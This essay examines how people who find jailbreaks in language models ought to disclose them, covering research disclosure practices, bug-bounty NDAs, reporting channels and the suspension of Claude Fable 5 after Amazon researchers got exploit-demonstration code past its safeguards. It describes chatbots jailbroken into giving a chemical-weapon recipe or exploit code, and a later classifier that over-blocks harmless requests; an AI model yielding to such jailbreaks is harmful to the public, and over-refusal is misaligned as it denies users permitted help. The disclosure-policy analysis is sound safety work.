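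So before publishing the method, Dana needs some reason to think that Halden can fix the problem and that publicity will make it do so. After two unanswered emails, Mindgard had good reason to expect that Moonshot would keep ignoring it, but publicity could not repair the copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded. By the same reasoning, Mindgard was right to publish its finding without the essential details.

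The totals don't show who is responsible for each misuse. When Halden ignores a report with a deadline, 10 of the 13.4 expected misuses happen because Dana publishes, but Halden could have prevented all 10 by reading the report during the three months before publication.

### What researchers say they did

Academic papers on jailbreaks often include a statement about disclosure. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues published an automated way to produce jailbreaks and the code for it. They shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. They justified publishing in full by saying that the techniques were straightforward and that any determined team would eventually have discovered them.

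Later that year, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that they had gotten ChatGPT to reproduce some of its training text, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. Nasr and Carlini had also worked on the paper with Zou, so even the same researchers did not always disclose in the same way in 2023.

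Disclosure practices still varied in 2026. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports that its researchers notified OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI before submitting the paper. They released only part of their data and will give vetted safety researchers the rest under an agreement. They admit that publication could enable misuse but judge that the benefit of a shared test to safety research outweighs that risk.

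*ADVERSA* (2026) notified no developer, because the general strategies that worked were already widely known. That is a reasonable excuse for publishing the strategies but a weaker one for not telling the developers, because the paper withheld the exact wording in case it helped attackers. If the wording could help an attacker, it could also help a developer test its safeguards, and sending it would have taken almost no effort.

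*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) justifies publication on the grounds of transparency. Its researchers sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January, and the disclosure process was still under way when they submitted the paper. They also provide a public database of prompt templates, which they consider essential for defenders to understand what gets past current filters. The four developers didn't need the database for this because they had the reports. The argument is stronger for other developers and for researchers who build defenses, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't have requested the templates, as *PAST2HARM*'s readers must.

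These statements are the researchers' own accounts and rarely cover what a developer did with a report. They can show whether somebody tried to warn the company, but not whether the warning made anyone safer.

### The Menlo Report and the USENIX rules

Computer security researchers took their main ethical principles from medicine. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, adapted the Belmont Report, an American guide from the 1970s to research on human subjects. Their work, which the US Department of Homeland Security funded, sets out four principles:

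- Respect for persons means getting people's informed consent where possible and considering those whom the research affects without their taking part.
- Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing the likely harms against the benefits.
- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest means checking which laws apply, being open about methods and results, and accepting responsibility for one's actions.

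Beneficence is the principle most relevant to Dana's post. Researchers should ask how criminals might use a published result, and whether the harm could outweigh the benefit to society. The applause Dana gets online doesn't count as such a benefit. *The Menlo Report* discusses public disclosure of flaws under the principle of justice. It warns that developers may bear the burden while attackers benefit first, because attackers can sometimes exploit a flaw faster than anyone can repair it. An embargo gives the developer time to work on a repair before the flaw becomes public.

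*The Menlo Report* recommends no way to enforce any of this. Conferences can enforce their own rules because researchers want their papers accepted. The computing association USENIX required every submission to its 2026 security conference, one of the most prestigious in the field, to include a page on ethics. Its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) told researchers to list everyone their work might affect, describe the possible harms and what they had done to reduce them, and explain separately why they did the research and why they chose to publish it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) gives two reasons for such rules: publishing a method can itself enable attacks, and researchers may not notice the ethical problems in their own work.

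USENIX expected researchers to tell the responsible parties as soon as they found a flaw. Researchers who preferred to wait had to show why the delay was better for users or the public, and the conference could reject their paper if they didn't. They also had to say whom they had told and what happened as a result. Copying an earlier paper's procedure was not enough. USENIX also noted that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish at all.

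*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) is one example of following these rules. Its researchers considered developers, users, organizations that rely on AI, society at large, and their own team, who might find the models' answers distressing to read. They shared their full collection of successful jailbreaks only with the affected developers.

The usual objection is that such statements become a formality. The researchers who write them want to publish, and a page written the week before the deadline can't show whether they thought about ethics before or after the experiment. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the security research community for *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. Several warned that too much regulation would encourage mere compliance, such as asking a language model to write the ethics section. USENIX first made the section mandatory for its 2025 conference,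 and the first-round rejection rate exceeded 20%, mainly because papers lacked one. Reviewers can't spot an insincere section as easily as a missing one.

*REPRO* (2026) shows that a disclosure statement can commit researchers to very little. Under the heading of responsible disclosure, its researchers say they intend to notify affected companies in future work when they find new kinds of attack. They released code that lets readers generate their own jailbreaks, but they don't say whether they notified anyone this time.

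USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, strongly encourages an ethics section but no longer requires one. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds or ask for more information, and the organizers want to save their effort for research with new or substantial risks. The change seems sensible, provided reviewers can recognize a risky paper without an ethics section, and a working jailbreak for a well-defended model should be easy to recognize.

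A statement is still useful when it makes claims that somebody can check. If Dana writes that she told Halden on March 3, Halden can contradict her, but nobody can contradict a claim that she carefully balanced the risks and benefits.

### A weakness that several developers share

If Dana's method also works on chatbots from three other companies, Halden's repair won't protect their customers. But if she tells all four companies, more people will know the method, and any of them may leak it.

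Software researchers disagree about how widely to share a flaw. CERT/CC will tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, sometimes including vendors whose products don't have the flaw. Project Zero normally tells only whoever is responsible for fixing it, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. Even under Project Zero's rule, Dana should tell all four companies, because each has to fix its own chatbot.

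The deadline is harder to choose, because the slowest company would like to set it for everyone. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers. The companies had agreed on a date in January 2018, but Google published several days early after outsiders began to work out the flaws from the repairs. Dana could avoid some of this trouble by giving all four companies the same date and telling them in advance what she will release. If one company misses the date, she can publish a summary and withhold the method until that company's customers are safe too.

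If Dana has good reason to think that a method works on other chatbots, perhaps because the companies train their models in similar ways, she should try at least the popular ones before publishing, though she doesn't have to test them all. USENIX's 2026 guidelines suggest that researchers who find a widespread flaw consider going through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. That would help Dana, since a hobbyist on her own has little chance of getting four companies to agree.

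Sometimes the developers aren't the best people to tell first. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studies the tendency of many models to recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker could register one of the invented names and fill the package with malicious code. The author gave the names that the models had in common to a security firm and to the security team of PyPI, which runs a large public collection of packages. Dealing with the names at PyPI could protect people whichever model they used. The paper no longer prints any name that an outsider could register, but this correction can't withdraw the names printed in earlier versions, which the author acknowledges are already public.

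### A weakness that nobody can repair

An embargo assumes that the company will use the time to fix the flaw. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) says that jailbreaks like the ones it describes are inherently complex to fix. The researchers reported theirs to three developers and got no meaningful feedback from one of them.

When a vendor says it can't or won't fix a flaw, Project Zero treats the flaw as an ordinary bug and publishes the details. This stops vendors from dismissing a report and still expecting silence. It would be a bad rule for Dana to follow, because a recipe for poisonous gas is still dangerous even if Halden says it can't fix the chatbot. But if she promised to stay silent until the problem was fixed, Halden could keep her quiet forever by never fixing it.

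She can avoid both by asking Halden to mitigate the flaw if it can't fully repair it. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes a step called "Mitigate What You Cannot Fix". Halden could watch for accounts that use the method, limit what new customers can do, or stop offering the chatbot for chemistry. If none of that works, it can withdraw the model. So a deadline still makes sense for a hosted chatbot even if nobody knows how to repair it, and Halden is responsible for keeping it on sale after the deadline.

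The developer of an open-weight model has no such options for the copies people have downloaded. A short embargo still gives it time to warn users and the companies that host the model, but a longer one gains nothing. Dana should then publish a summary so that people who rely on the model know about the weakness, leaving out the working details unless they are already easy to find. The developer is responsible for having released something it can't recall, while Dana is responsible for any misuse by people who needed her wording, who are probably few.

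She may still want to publish the method one day, so that other researchers can learn from it. With a hosted chatbot, she can wait until Halden retires the model, but before publishing she should check that the method doesn't work on its replacement.

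## What do companies owe to people who report weaknesses?

Dana should have emailed Halden before posting her method if Halden had an address for such reports and somebody who read them. If it didn't, nobody can fairly blame her for not reporting privately, because people aren't to blame for failing to do what they couldn't do.

The lack of a reporting channel excuses her failure to warn Halden, but not her decision to post wording that anyone could paste, since she could have published a summary instead. She also needs to have looked for a channel, so she can't use this excuse if Halden's website gives an address for safety reports and she never checked.

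For the channel to be usable, Halden has to provide an address, accept reports from people like her, pass them to staff who can act on them, and ask for nothing in return that a reasonable person would refuse. Much of the dispute is about the last condition, because the channels that pay the most require reporters to keep quiet indefinitely.

### Where a jailbreak report can go

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that outsiders often had no way to report a jailbreak to the developer. They found concrete routes only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta left jailbreaks out of their disclosure programs, which deal with conventional security problems such as ways into other people's accounts. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave's organization tests models for developers, so both could benefit from the open,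 paid channels they recommend. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages support most of what they say about those two companies.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Accepted applicants can send reports at any time but must sign an NDA. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It also requires an application and an NDA. Dana has no record in the field, so she might not get into either program. Her finding wouldn't qualify anyway, because both programs are about biology and she got a recipe for gas.

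In Anthropic's case, Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they say that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that helps with chemical or biological weapons. In its public bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from rewards but gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, though it's unclear whether this covers emailed jailbreaks. Anthropic also takes reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 through a separate program, which requires no NDA.

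OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that also excludes jailbreaks. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. It won't pay for a jailbreak that only produces rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Under such a rule, Halden could reject Dana's report because her recipe is in the library, even though it had trained its chatbot to refuse to provide it.

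*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. It found that Google's bounty accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and directs reports of harmful content to other channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's two in-product options. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gives no receipt. The other is a form for reporting illegal content, with a warning that filling it in doesn't guarantee any action. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works.

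SpaceXAI tells people to email reports about its models to a safety address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one reporter's account of one email, and somebody at xAI may have acted on it without telling him. But a reporter who hears nothing can't tell whether to wait or warn somebody else.

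Even people with contacts at AI companies get uneven treatment. Gleave says that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to fix problems, and don't guarantee that they will act.

Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels for reporting flaws. Only three of the 12 reporting systems accepted anonymous reports, which matters to people who broke a company's terms to find a flaw. Nine allowed public disclosure, but six of those belonged to outside bodies rather than developers.

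So whether Dana is to blame for not reporting depends on how Halden handles reports. If Halden had published an address for them, as Anthropic does, she should have used it. If it had answered like xAI, one email would have fulfilled her duty to warn the company, but she would still have had a duty to be careful about what she published next.

### What the NDAs forbid

People in Anthropic's biology bounty may say that the program exists and that they are taking part. They need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed, or any information about the models they tested. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) both put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA.

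Someone who signs a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) gives up the right to set a deadline. As in the earlier worked example, reporting privately without a deadline is riskier if the company may ignore the report. A company that runs a bounty is probably less likely than most to ignore a report, but a careful person could still reasonably decline to sign. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would accept an NDA just to tell an organization what is wrong with it.

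The companies have good reasons for some secrecy. If a participant published a working biology jailbreak before the company fixed the weakness, attackers could use it immediately. The test questions are also sensitive because they show which information the company considers most dangerous. Even after a fix, a jailbreak can still be dangerous, because it may work on another model or work again after a small change.

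These are reasons to withhold the wording and the questions, perhaps permanently, but not to stop a participant from saying that she found a universal jailbreak in April and that the company took nine weeks to fix it. Disclosing that would help customers and governments judge the company without helping an attacker much.

Anthropic accepts something like this for ordinary software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company aims to follow the industry's usual 90-day deadline when it reports flaws in other people's programs. Its public bounty policy says the company supports researchers' right to publish, provided they coordinate the timing and wait for its written confirmation. Jailbreaks may deserve more caution than software flaws, but that is a reason to publish less detail rather than nothing.

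The NDAs can also stop researchers from warning other developers whose chatbots share the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether a bounty participant may give such a warning. The remedy could be as simple as Anthropic's public policy for software flaws, in which the company says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws elsewhere.

### Who decides how serious a finding is

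Developers grade the reports they receive. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to judge how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are, and pays according to its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to give low grades because they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. They also say a finding that one company rates as top severity might barely interest another.

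This shows a conflict of interest but doesn't show that any company has graded dishonestly. A company might also hesitate to publish a detailed biology rubric, since an attacker could learn from it which parts of an answer matter most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the rubric to have enough detail for an expert in the field to check a grade, and they want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. The appeal seems more useful to members of the public than the rubric, because they couldn't judge a biology answer themselves but could understand that an expert had overruled the company.

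### Why companies limit reports

Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty because, it says, repairing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google could be right about the hardest cases, but then it would have more reason to hear about them early. It can watch for accounts that use a reported jailbreak while its researchers work on a lasting repair.

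A more practical objection is that a company that accepts reports from anyone may receive more than it can handle. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes people submitting AI-written reports to open-source projects. Participants in a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which catalogs software flaws, said that the growing number of reports was adding work at every stage from sorting to repair. An AI company might receive thousands of trivial reports, such as screenshots of a chatbot swearing, for each report about a weapon. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) gave a similar reason for making an earlier bounty invite-only, namely that the company wanted to respond to submissions with timely feedback. That program, which has since ended, covered chemical, biological, radiological and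 nuclear weapons.

Developers can reduce this work without shutting people out. For software flaws, Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close theoretical reports produced by AI or an automated scanner. A jailbreak is often easier to check than a software flaw, because an employee can paste the prompt into the model and read the answer. Judging whether that answer would help someone make a weapon takes longer and requires an expert, but experts only need to see the reports that pass the first check. A company flooded with bad reports can be excused for answering slowly or declining to pay, but it should still give people somewhere to send a good one.

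### The incentive not to know

A report can also hurt the company that receives it. Suppose Dana emails Halden on March 3 and the stranger injures his neighbor in June. The neighbor's lawyer can use her email to argue that Halden knew about the gap for three months and did too little. Without the email, Halden could more easily say it didn't know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a 2024 warning from legal scholars about documenting risks: "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence."

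They suggest that this may explain some of the silence that reporters meet. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from advanced AI, and later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that at least one developer cares about lawsuits, but not that any developer has left a report unopened for fear of them. An understaffed inbox would explain the silence at xAI just as well.

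Ignoring reports may not protect a company. Dana keeps a copy of her email, and an automated reply is good evidence that it arrived. A company with no inbox avoids that problem, so companies have an incentive to make reporting difficult. Doing so is morally worse than reading a report and failing to fix the problem in time, because the company has decided in advance not to learn about any weakness people might report.

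An outside body can weaken the incentive by keeping its own dated record of the report and passing the report on. Halden could then no longer choose whether a record exists, and its best defense would be to show that it acted quickly.

### Getting a report to everyone who needs it

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal. Its 34 authors, who include lawyers, security specialists and AI researchers, call for three changes: a standard flaw report with rules for researchers, wider disclosure programs with a safe harbor, and a center to coordinate the reports.

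In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel explain how these would work. A flaw report includes the system, the time of the test, a description of the problem, the steps to reproduce it, and the policy the behavior violates. If the problem is in the model's output, the report should also include how often it happens. Dana would have to write that her wording produced the recipe in, say, 14 of 20 attempts, and Halden would learn much more from that than from one screenshot. She would also follow a checklist for good-faith testing, and Halden would promise not to sue her if she kept to its rules.

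Dana would send the report to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to every company and agency that needed it, set a period before publication, and handle requests for more time. If Halden wanted another month, it would have to persuade the center rather than Dana. The center would help most with flaws that affect several developers. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, similarly calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

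HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for companies including Anthropic, supports the idea of a central hub in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. But Cohen and Sherrets, who wrote the piece for HackerOne, also helped write the paper it discusses, and HackerOne sells the kind of service that paper recommends. Their support shows that a bounty company finds the plan workable, but it isn't an independent assessment.

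FLARE-AI, a free tool from the researchers behind the 2026 survey, is a first attempt at routing reports. Dana would first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it did involve such material, the tool would direct her to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Otherwise she would fill in 6 to 30 fields, depending on how much she had to say. The tool would then produce a machine-readable report and suggest recipients. She could choose among them or download the report and send it herself.

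One place to send a report is CERT/CC, which already handles reports of software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists will review a report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a public identification number and publish a note about it. A public note about a jailbreak would warn Halden's customers even without Halden's consent.

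FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched on July 1, 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called the project early-stage and said that its success depended on developers choosing to take part. FLARE-AI can't make Halden answer a report it delivers.

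### A clearinghouse and narrower NDAs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks all year from people whose identity it had checked. It would grade each jailbreak on a common scale and have outside specialists examine the dangerous answers. It would then tell all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a repair. Afterward it would help the finder publish, pay a reward, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

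Developers would fund the rewards and help write the grading scale, which would give them some influence over the body that grades them. Its independence would depend on who hired the graders and whether developers could stop the funding after an embarrassing result. A clearinghouse that stored working jailbreaks would also attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues warn of the same danger in centralizing reports, and designed FLARE-AI so that it doesn't store them.

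Building such an organization would take time, but a developer could narrow its NDA within a week. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let companies keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. Participants could publish a general account after a repair or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. These terms would keep secret nearly everything that could help an attacker, while still letting participants publish the sentence about the nine-week repair.

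Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to share jailbreaks and fixes with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the 2026 survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish how much they use the agreement.

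The British agencies are more cautious. *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post by the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, explored how far software security methods could help with AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the agencies recommended that a company define what it wants people to find, look for and deal with weaknesses itself before launching a reporting program, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also said that a company needs good basic security first, and that a program doesn't automatically make a model safer. Without this groundwork, companies might not handle reports properly, according to Professional Security.

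That caution is a good reason to prepare before offering large rewards to the public, but a weaker reason to delay opening an inbox for reports, because people will find jailbreaks whether or not the company is ready to hear about them.

### The duties that most proposals share

The proposals differ in detail, but most of them would have a developer do at least the following:

- Give outsiders a clear way to report serious jailbreaks, and say what it covers.
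- Make sure that a report reaches staff who can reproduce the problem and work on it, and keep the reporter informed.
- Tell other affected developers, or let the reporter tell them.
- Allow some public account after a repair or a reasonable period, without the details that would help an attacker.

If Halden did all this, Dana would find it hard to defend posting her method without writing to the company first. None of these duties requires Halden to pay her. The proposals encourage rewards, but even with no budget for bounties, Halden has a duty to listen because it released a product that can hurt people.

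The proposals differ on how much the public should learn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want regular public figures for each model, while the British agencies left open how public a program should be. The proposals also differ on which flaws to cover. Longpre and Appel want programs to cover all kinds of safety problems, including bad mental health advice, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave concentrate on jailbreaks that could help with serious attacks. A broad program would catch more of the harm that ordinary users encounter, but it would also produce far more reports to sort.

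They disagree most sharply about anonymity. Longpre and Appel want people to be able to report anonymously. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak, which makes sense if it will pay them and trust them to keep an embargo. But Dana broke Halden's terms of service to find her jailbreak, and if reporting it means giving her name, she may decide that posting it anonymously is safer. A clearinghouse could let her report anonymously and check her identity only if she wants the reward.

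## Who was responsible for the suspension of Claude Fable 5?

When Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, the company, unlike Dana, could easily report it. Amazon could contact Anthropic directly, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, could speak to the US Treasury secretary. By the end of that week, the government had restricted the model and Anthropic had switched it off for everybody. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker used the weakness. The harm in dispute is the shutdown, which left users without the model for nearly three weeks.

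### What is confirmed

Anthropic's announcements give the main dates:

- **June 9:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work.
- **June 12:** At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models. It suspended both for every customer.
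- **June 26:** The government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again.
- **June 30:** The government lifted the controls.
- **July 1:** Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public.

The order covered foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. It did not demand a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But US export rules treat giving a foreigner access as an export even if that person is in the United States, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

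Anthropic confirmed on June 30 that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. The Miami Herald reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the year before, had already written that "a highly credible trusted partner" of Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak. Amazon has confirmed very little. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

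### What unnamed sources add

Most of what the public knows about June 11 and 12 comes from people whom the press doesn't name.

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found. On June 11, according to two people familiar with Amazon, Jassy brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy reportedly added that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him too.

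Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* relays a different account from Politico's source, who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. This matters for judging Jassy, because answering an official's question is different from volunteering a complaint about another company. Axios also reported that at least five other companies called officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell how much Amazon's warning mattered on its own.

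The two sides disagree most about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to withdraw the model. The Wall Street Journal's sources put it at nearly 24 hours, according to Financial Express. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead links the 90-minute deadline to the letter that arrived after 5 p.m. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, so the 24-hour account can be right only if officials started pressing Anthropic almost as soon as their call ended.

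Sacks wrote that officials issued the order "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder. Sacks is not neutral, but a refusal would be consistent with Anthropic's public argument that the finding didn't justify a recall.

The finding may not have been the only reason for the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists concerns about unauthorized Chinese access among the reported causes. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same bypass, though the basis for their suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came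 out, partly because Anthropic had widened access to an earlier Mythos model. One of the new users was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. If the Post is right, Amazon's report may have given officials an opportunity to do something some of them already wanted to do.

### What the researchers found

Amazon's researchers made ordinary requests about code and got security help that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to withhold. According to *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a Luta Security post by the company's chief executive, Katie Moussouris, the researchers used open-source programs with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model identified several flaws and, in one case, also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

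Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. It reported that three, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Eight reproduced the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. If those results are right, the finding gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

Anthropic had a large stake in these results because it had filed to list its shares and its best product was offline. It also chose both the models and the standard for calling two answers the same. Even if a neutral party had run the test, it would have revealed little about what the technique might have drawn out of Fable 5 on harder code, because the flaws that weaker models could find were known or planted. Amazon's experiment has the same limit, since it couldn't show that the technique unlocked the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusual.

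Outside opinion mostly supports Anthropic, but nobody quoted in these accounts claims to have repeated its comparison. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. He was not neutral by then, because he had organized an open letter against the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed the letter. GeekWire counts Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, among the independent experts who questioned how severe the finding was.

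The most useful check would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), because it belongs to the same department that issued the order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This report of CAISI's opinion is secondhand, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole rather than Amazon's finding.

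### The administration's case

Anthropic's comparison with other models doesn't fully answer the administration's concern. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. On this view, the problem was that a model with exceptional hacking skills was available to anyone and its safeguards had let something through, so it doesn't matter much that GPT-5.5 could find the same simple flaws. Anthropic had repeatedly said that those skills were too dangerous to give to the public. Officials who believed it, and who heard on a Thursday that the safeguards had failed, had some reason to act before a full study of how serious the failure was.

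They also thought Anthropic had handled the report poorly. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" about the release. The source said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. The Decoder notes that Anthropic had welcomed a new executive order on security reviews but released Fable 5 before the review process existed.

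Anthropic later published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which partly supports the administration's position. Anthropic classes finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk, and fixing simple flaws as benign. But it classes exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A demonstration of how to exploit a flaw seems closer to exploit development than to the "routine defensive cybersecurity work" the company described, even if the flaw was minor and a smaller model could have written the same demonstration.

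The case for what the government did next is weaker. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials several times about the planned release and that they hadn't objected. The government had also helped test the safeguards before launch. The order also reached well beyond the danger it was meant to address. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation called it "not well thought-out" in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, and noted that it stopped even Canadian and British employees of Anthropic from doing research.

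### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, described the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, previously known flaws. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything.

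That last argument is strong, because nobody knows how to build a model that resists every jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, which no company could have provided. However, the official who spoke to Axios would apply the stricter treatment only to models at the level of Mythos or above. Holding the most dangerous models to a higher standard isn't absurd, as long as the standard doesn't require them to resist every jailbreak.

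Fable 5 was also harder to jailbreak than its predecessors. 0DIN, which makes a tool for testing models against known jailbreaks, counted 130 that still worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The shutdown interrupted 0DIN's testing of Fable 5, so 11 is a minimum. These counts don't measure how harmful the answers were, but they make it hard to argue that Anthropic had been careless about safeguards in general.

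### Moussouris's case

Moussouris thinks there was no jailbreak. People who defend software need to find flaws, repair them and check the repairs, and in her view the model did what it should when it helped with that. She also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without making the model worse for defenders.

She read the paper because Anthropic asked her to review it, but she told The Atlantic that the company isn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. An unnamed official responded to her analysis by calling her a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she was right.

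Moussouris's claim that this wasn't a bypass depends on how "bypass" is defined. Amazon's researchers got an answer that the safeguards were supposed to block, if only as a safety margin. By the definition used here, that is a jailbreak, though possibly a harmless one. Anthropic put it in its "minor" category. The Miami Herald reported that Moussouris had described the technique to the Washington Examiner as a way around the guardrails to the broader abilities of Mythos. But she wrote the opposite in her own post, which is better evidence of her opinion than a summary of an interview.

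Her prediction about the fix was half right. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the company says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier now flags harmless requests more often, including those from the defenders she was worried about.

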